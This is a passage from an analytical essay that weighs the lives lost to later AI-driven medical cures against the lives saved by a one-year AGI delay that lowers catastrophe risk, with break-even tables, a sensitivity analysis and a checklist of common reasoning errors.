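If AI would prevent every death as soon as it arrived, a year's delay would cause 62 million deaths. Dividing by 8.2 billion gives a break-even point of 0.76 percentage points. (With the 2.5% death rate in Bostrom's models, it would be about 2.5 points.)

With the inputs in the table, far fewer people die because of the delay:

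62 million × 0.3 × 0.5 = 9.3 million deaths

The break-even point falls to 0.11 points. Late cures cause these deaths only if the AI turns out to be safe. Accounting for that would lower the total by a tenth, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the inputs.

Counting years of life lowers the break-even point again, because extinction would kill many young people. The 9.3 million patients would lose 15 years each, or about 140 million years. In an extinction, 8.2 billion people would lose 40 years each, or 328 billion years. Dividing the first total by the second gives 0.04 percentage points.

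A count of years also has to include the time people gain if a catastrophe comes later. Even if the delay doesn't make AI any safer, everyone gets another year before the danger arrives. *How would you estimate the value of delaying AGI by 1 day* argues for delay on this basis alone. With a 10% risk and the population rounded up to 10 billion, each day's delay gives people a billion more days of life on average. Using a rough price of $0.50 per day of life, taken from the charity evaluator GiveWell, the post values a day's delay at about $500 million. By the same reasoning, a year's delay in this example gives people 820 million more years of life on average, nearly six times what the patients lose.

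If safe AI would improve everyone's life, a year's delay also means a year without that improvement, and this loss could cancel the gain from postponing a catastrophe. With a 90% chance that the AI is safe, an improvement of about 11% would be enough to do so. The post calls the loss negligible and says that AI would have to be extremely powerful and well aligned to double the value of people's lives, but that is a much larger improvement than the 11% needed. The results below for ordinary cures leave out both the gain and the loss. Someone who expects AI to bring cures but otherwise change life very little should therefore favour delay more strongly than these results suggest, and someone who expects it to make everyone much better off should favour delay less.

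### Which combinations favour delay

If the year's safety work removes a tenth of the 10% risk, the risk falls by one percentage point, which saves 82 million lives in expectation. If it removes only a hundredth, the risk falls by 0.1 points, which saves 8.2 million. The table shows the lives saved minus the lives lost because cures arrive later, so a plus sign means that delay is better.

| | AI would prevent every death at once | AI prevents 30%, with half pass-through | The same, in years of life |
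|---|---|---|---|
| Break-even point | 0.76 points | 0.11 points | 0.04 points |
| Risk falls by 1 point | +20 million lives | +73 million lives | +3.1 billion years |
| Risk falls by 0.1 points | −54 million lives | −1 million lives | +190 million years |

If the risk falls by one point, the delay is worthwhile even under the assumption about medicine that most favours acceleration. If it falls by 0.1 points, the answer depends on what AI can cure and whether we count lives or years of life. The middle result is so close to zero that a slightly lower pass-through would reverse it.

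### Subtracting the risks the delay adds

The calculation so far counts only the delay's effect on the risk from AI. On the earlier assumption, another year of exposure to other threats, such as nuclear war, adds 0.1 percentage points to the total risk. With that included, the total risk falls by 0.9 points in the favourable case. In the unfavourable case it doesn't fall, so 9.3 million people die and the delay makes no one else safer.

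The agreement could also fail. Suppose a developer outside it takes the lead during the year, and its AI carries a 20% risk instead of the 9% the careful developers would have achieved. Each 1% chance of this happening adds 0.11 percentage points of risk. In the favourable case, a chance of about 7% is enough to bring the delay down to its break-even point of 0.11. Anyone who supports the delay therefore needs good reason to think inspectors would catch a cheat, or that nobody outside the agreement is close behind.

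The next table leaves out that possibility and subtracts only the 0.1 points.

| What counts | Break-even point, before the added risk | Result if AI risk falls by 1 point | Result if AI risk falls by 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives of people now alive | 0.11 points | +64 million lives | −9 million lives |
| Their years of life, with ordinary cures | 0.04 points | +2.8 billion years | −140 million years |
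| Their years of life, if safe AI lets them live 1,400 years | 0.6 points | +33 billion years | −70 billion years |
| Future people too, if humanity would last 500 years | 0.2 points | +3.5 years of humanity's future | −1 year |
| Future people too, if humanity would last a million years | 0.0001 points | +9,000 years of humanity's future | −1 year |

The third row uses Bostrom's formula with today's death rate and assumes that AI would have prevented every death in the year. Its break-even point is much higher than the second row's, partly because it assumes that a patient who dies just before the treatment arrives loses as many years as a victim of extinction. The last two rows again count a whole year of humanity's future as lost to the delay.

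Delay is better in all five rows if the AI risk falls by a full point, and speed is better in all five if it falls by 0.1 points. The choice of valuation greatly changes the size of the result, but it changes which option is better only when the fall in total risk is between the smallest and largest break-even points. If the total risk fell by 0.3 points, for example, delay would be worthwhile in every row except the third.

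### Which input matters most

The sensitivity table starts from the favourable result of 64 million lives saved and changes one input at a time. The ranges come from the earlier estimates, except that the upper end for the rise in other risks is an assumption.

| Input | Range | Lives saved by the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths a year | 59 to 62.4 million | 65 to 64 million |
| Share of deaths that AI would prevent | 10% to 60% | 71 to 55 million |
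| Pass-through | 0.2 to 0.8 | 70 to 59 million |
| Catastrophe probability without the delay | 5% to 50% | 24 to 390 million |
| Rise in other risks | 0 to 2 points | 73 to −91 million |
| Share of the risk that the year removes | 1% to 64% | −9 to 500 million |

The answer depends most on the share of the risk that the slowdown removes. The upper value for that share, 64%, is Gan's fitted rate, and the lower value is the pessimist's guess used earlier. The rise in other risks matters second most, because it can turn a large gain into a large loss.

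The medical inputs matter much less in this case. Even if AI would immediately prevent every death, the delay would still save about 12 million lives on balance. The medical inputs could reverse the result only if the delay lowered the total risk by less than about three quarters of a percentage point. So accelerationists who accept the other inputs can't show that the delay would lose more lives than it saves by arguing that AI will be better at medicine than sceptics expect. They would do better to argue that a year of safety work achieves little, or that the delay would help a careless rival.

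A one-year delay can be worthwhile even when a longer one isn't. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, it removes 1 percentage point in the first year, 0.9 in the second and 0.81 in the third, while each year of delay causes roughly the same number of deaths by postponing cures. With the inputs in the table, further delay stops being worthwhile after about 15 years, or after two years if AI would immediately prevent every death.

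### A checklist of errors

Five mistakes are common in arguments about faster and slower AI, and each leaves a recognisable sign.

1. Counting every death as preventable. The sign is a claim that delay kills 62 million people a year, or 170,000 a day. Here that would overstate the deaths from late cures almost seven times.

2. Using the level of risk in place of its fall. The sign is that someone multiplies the catastrophe probability by the population and calls the result the number of lives a delay would save. A 10% risk means 820 million expected deaths, but a year that removes a tenth of it saves only 82 million. In *What is the risk level below which you'd be OK with unpausing*, one commenter would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction for each new GPT model, and another replies that this means 800,000 expected deaths. That is the right number for deciding whether to release a model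 or never release it. If a year's wait would remove a tenth of the risk, the number for judging the wait is 80,000. The level of risk matters only for the extra year that a later catastrophe gives everyone.

3. Assuming a safe baseline. The sign is that one of the options has no deaths or dangers attached to it. Advocates of delay make this mistake when they leave out the patients who die waiting and the other threats that continue meanwhile. Accelerationists make it when they count the cures as certain.

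4. Equating a pause with an equal delay in cures. The sign is that the length of the pause appears in the calculation where the delay to patients should be. There are two steps between them. If a 12-month halt in training delays AI by nine months, and pass-through is one half, patients wait four and a half months longer. With AI preventing 30% of deaths, that would cause about 7 million deaths, compared with 18.6 million if cures came a full year late. The shorter delay to AI may also leave less time for safety work, so the estimate of the risk removed has to change too.

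5. Quoting one figure without a range. The sign is a precise total with no statement of what would change it. "A year's delay saves 64 million lives" follows correctly from the inputs above, but changing a single input can produce anything from 91 million lives lost to 500 million saved. It is more useful to give the break-even point with its own range. On the earlier cautious and optimistic estimates of AI medicine, that is 0.015 to 0.4 percentage points for people now alive, plus whatever risk the delay adds.
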